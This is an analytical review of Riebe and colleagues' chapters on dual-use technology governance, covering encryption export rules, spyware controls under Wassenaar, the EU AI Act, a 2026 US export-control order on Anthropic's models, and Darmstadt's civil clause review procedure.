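Riebe and colleagues connect this with the export rules, arguing that the exemptions helped American communication services spread around the world. For years these services did not use strong end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the companies could read what their users wrote. The liberalisation thus produced "surveillance intermediaries", a few companies from which security agencies could demand data instead of breaking the encryption of millions of people.

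Leaked documents support the claim that the companies took on this role, but the link to export policy is weaker. The exemption came before Facebook (2004) and Twitter (2006), so officials in 2000 can hardly have planned around them. The paper also mentions a simpler explanation for the exemption, that American companies needed encryption to do business abroad. A social network funded by advertising has its own reasons to keep messages readable, whatever the export rules are. Under the same exemption, messaging services introduced end-to-end encryption after 2013, which made surveillance more expensive.

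The paper does not show that the liberalisation of 2000 caused the companies to become intermediaries, or that anyone intended this. The researchers relied on academic literature, regulations and, for the NSA programmes, press articles found with keywords such as "Snowden" and "BULLRUN". They cite no records in which officials explain the decision by its value for surveillance, and they did not compare the United States with a country that kept stricter rules. The liberalisation probably did remove an obstacle to the companies' growth, so the connection is more than a coincidence.

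The paper also contradicts itself about two US bills on access to encrypted data, the EARN IT Act and the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act. It wrongly says in one place that both were passed in 2020, and in another that they were still under discussion.

### Spyware and AI models

Export controls on spyware have also run into problems, although spyware has a narrower purpose than encryption. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on export controls among 42 states, added "intrusion software" to their list. The controls apply to systems used to build, deliver or operate such software. According to Riebe and colleagues' 2024 chapter, security companies complained that the wording was vague and could restrict the tools they use to test computers for weaknesses. The members later made exceptions for some tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to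 find errors. Enforcement was also a problem. The Turkish government used the German program FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had not approved the export.

Wassenaar does not cover AI, according to both the 2024 chapter and its 2026 successor. Both present the EU's AI Act as a possible model for other governments. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires safeguards for others. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of the military side of civil–military dual use.

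The United States restricted AI models without waiting for an international list. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

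This export control was much more effective than most of those on encryption. Programmers anywhere can write encryption software from published descriptions, whereas customers reach Anthropic's models through the company, so a single order can cut them off. Governments may therefore be able to control a general-purpose technology as long as few companies supply it, which partly answers Lin. But withdrawing a model also ends its harmless uses, and such an order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

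### Should researchers govern themselves?

Riebe argues for participatory governance, in which researchers, companies and the public help decide how to handle dual-use risks. Developers often know what a system can do before any official has heard of it. In the 2024 chapter, Riebe and colleagues suggest that developers inform legislators, warn their managers about harmful applications and choose designs that are harder to misuse. But the chapter also cites a finding that law or a company's business strategy settles most ethical questions about software, which may leave developers little to decide.

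Dagmar Rychnovská has warned that this kind of governance turns researchers into agents of security. A lecturer who has to consider whether a student's project could help an enemy is doing part of a security official's job, and may adopt the official's idea of who the enemy is. The warning is awkward for Riebe because a human security approach is supposed to make it possible to treat the state as a threat. Wider participation helps only if participants can question what counts as a risk, rather than merely apply a government's list of dangers.

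### The civil clause at Darmstadt

The Technical University of Darmstadt has a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a voluntary commitment to peaceful goals and civilian purposes in research and teaching. Such clauses became popular in the German peace movement of the 1980s, and 76 German universities had one by 2024. Darmstadt made its first commitment in 1973, which concerned the sources of its research money. Its senate adopted the current clause in 2012 and agreed on a procedure for it in 2014, whereas many other universities have only a declaration.

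Researchers answer eight questions about their project. These cover whether it is basic research, whether its intent is peaceful and its purpose civilian, who pays for it, and whether the funder could delay or forbid publication. If a project raises concern, the ethics committee votes on a recommendation to the university's administration. The procedure is meant to help researchers think about the context of their work, not to shame anyone.

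A radar project for an arms manufacturer that wants to keep the results secret would probably fail review under the clause. A civilian-funded method for recognising vehicles in photographs would be more likely to pass, even if an army adopted it five years later. Face recognition for the police might also pass, because the review's question about civilian purpose expressly allows for the state's legitimate use of force. The clause follows the civil–military definition of dual use and gives less protection against harm that a government does to its own citizens. Neither chapter reports how many projects the committee has reviewed or advised against, so it is hard to know whether the procedure changes what people research.

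The 2026 chapter reuses most of the 2024 text, and Riebe's position has changed less than the debate around it. The criticism of civil clauses that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine came near the end of the 2024 chapter. Riebe and colleagues now open with it and add that German and European advisers have questioned the separation of civilian and military research funding. Critics say the clauses make it harder to equip the armed forces. In both versions, Riebe and colleagues reply that the clauses do not prevent all military-related research, though they also say some universities use them to prohibit it entirely. They still recommend that discussion and adaptation of the clauses continue.

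The newer chapter covers the German debate only up to 2024, but the proposal to merge civilian and military research funding would directly affect Darmstadt's procedure. Two of the eight questions are about the funder, on the assumption that military money comes from a military organisation or a company that sells to one. If a civilian ministry paid for both civilian and military research from the same budget, the committee could no longer learn much about a project's purpose from the answers.
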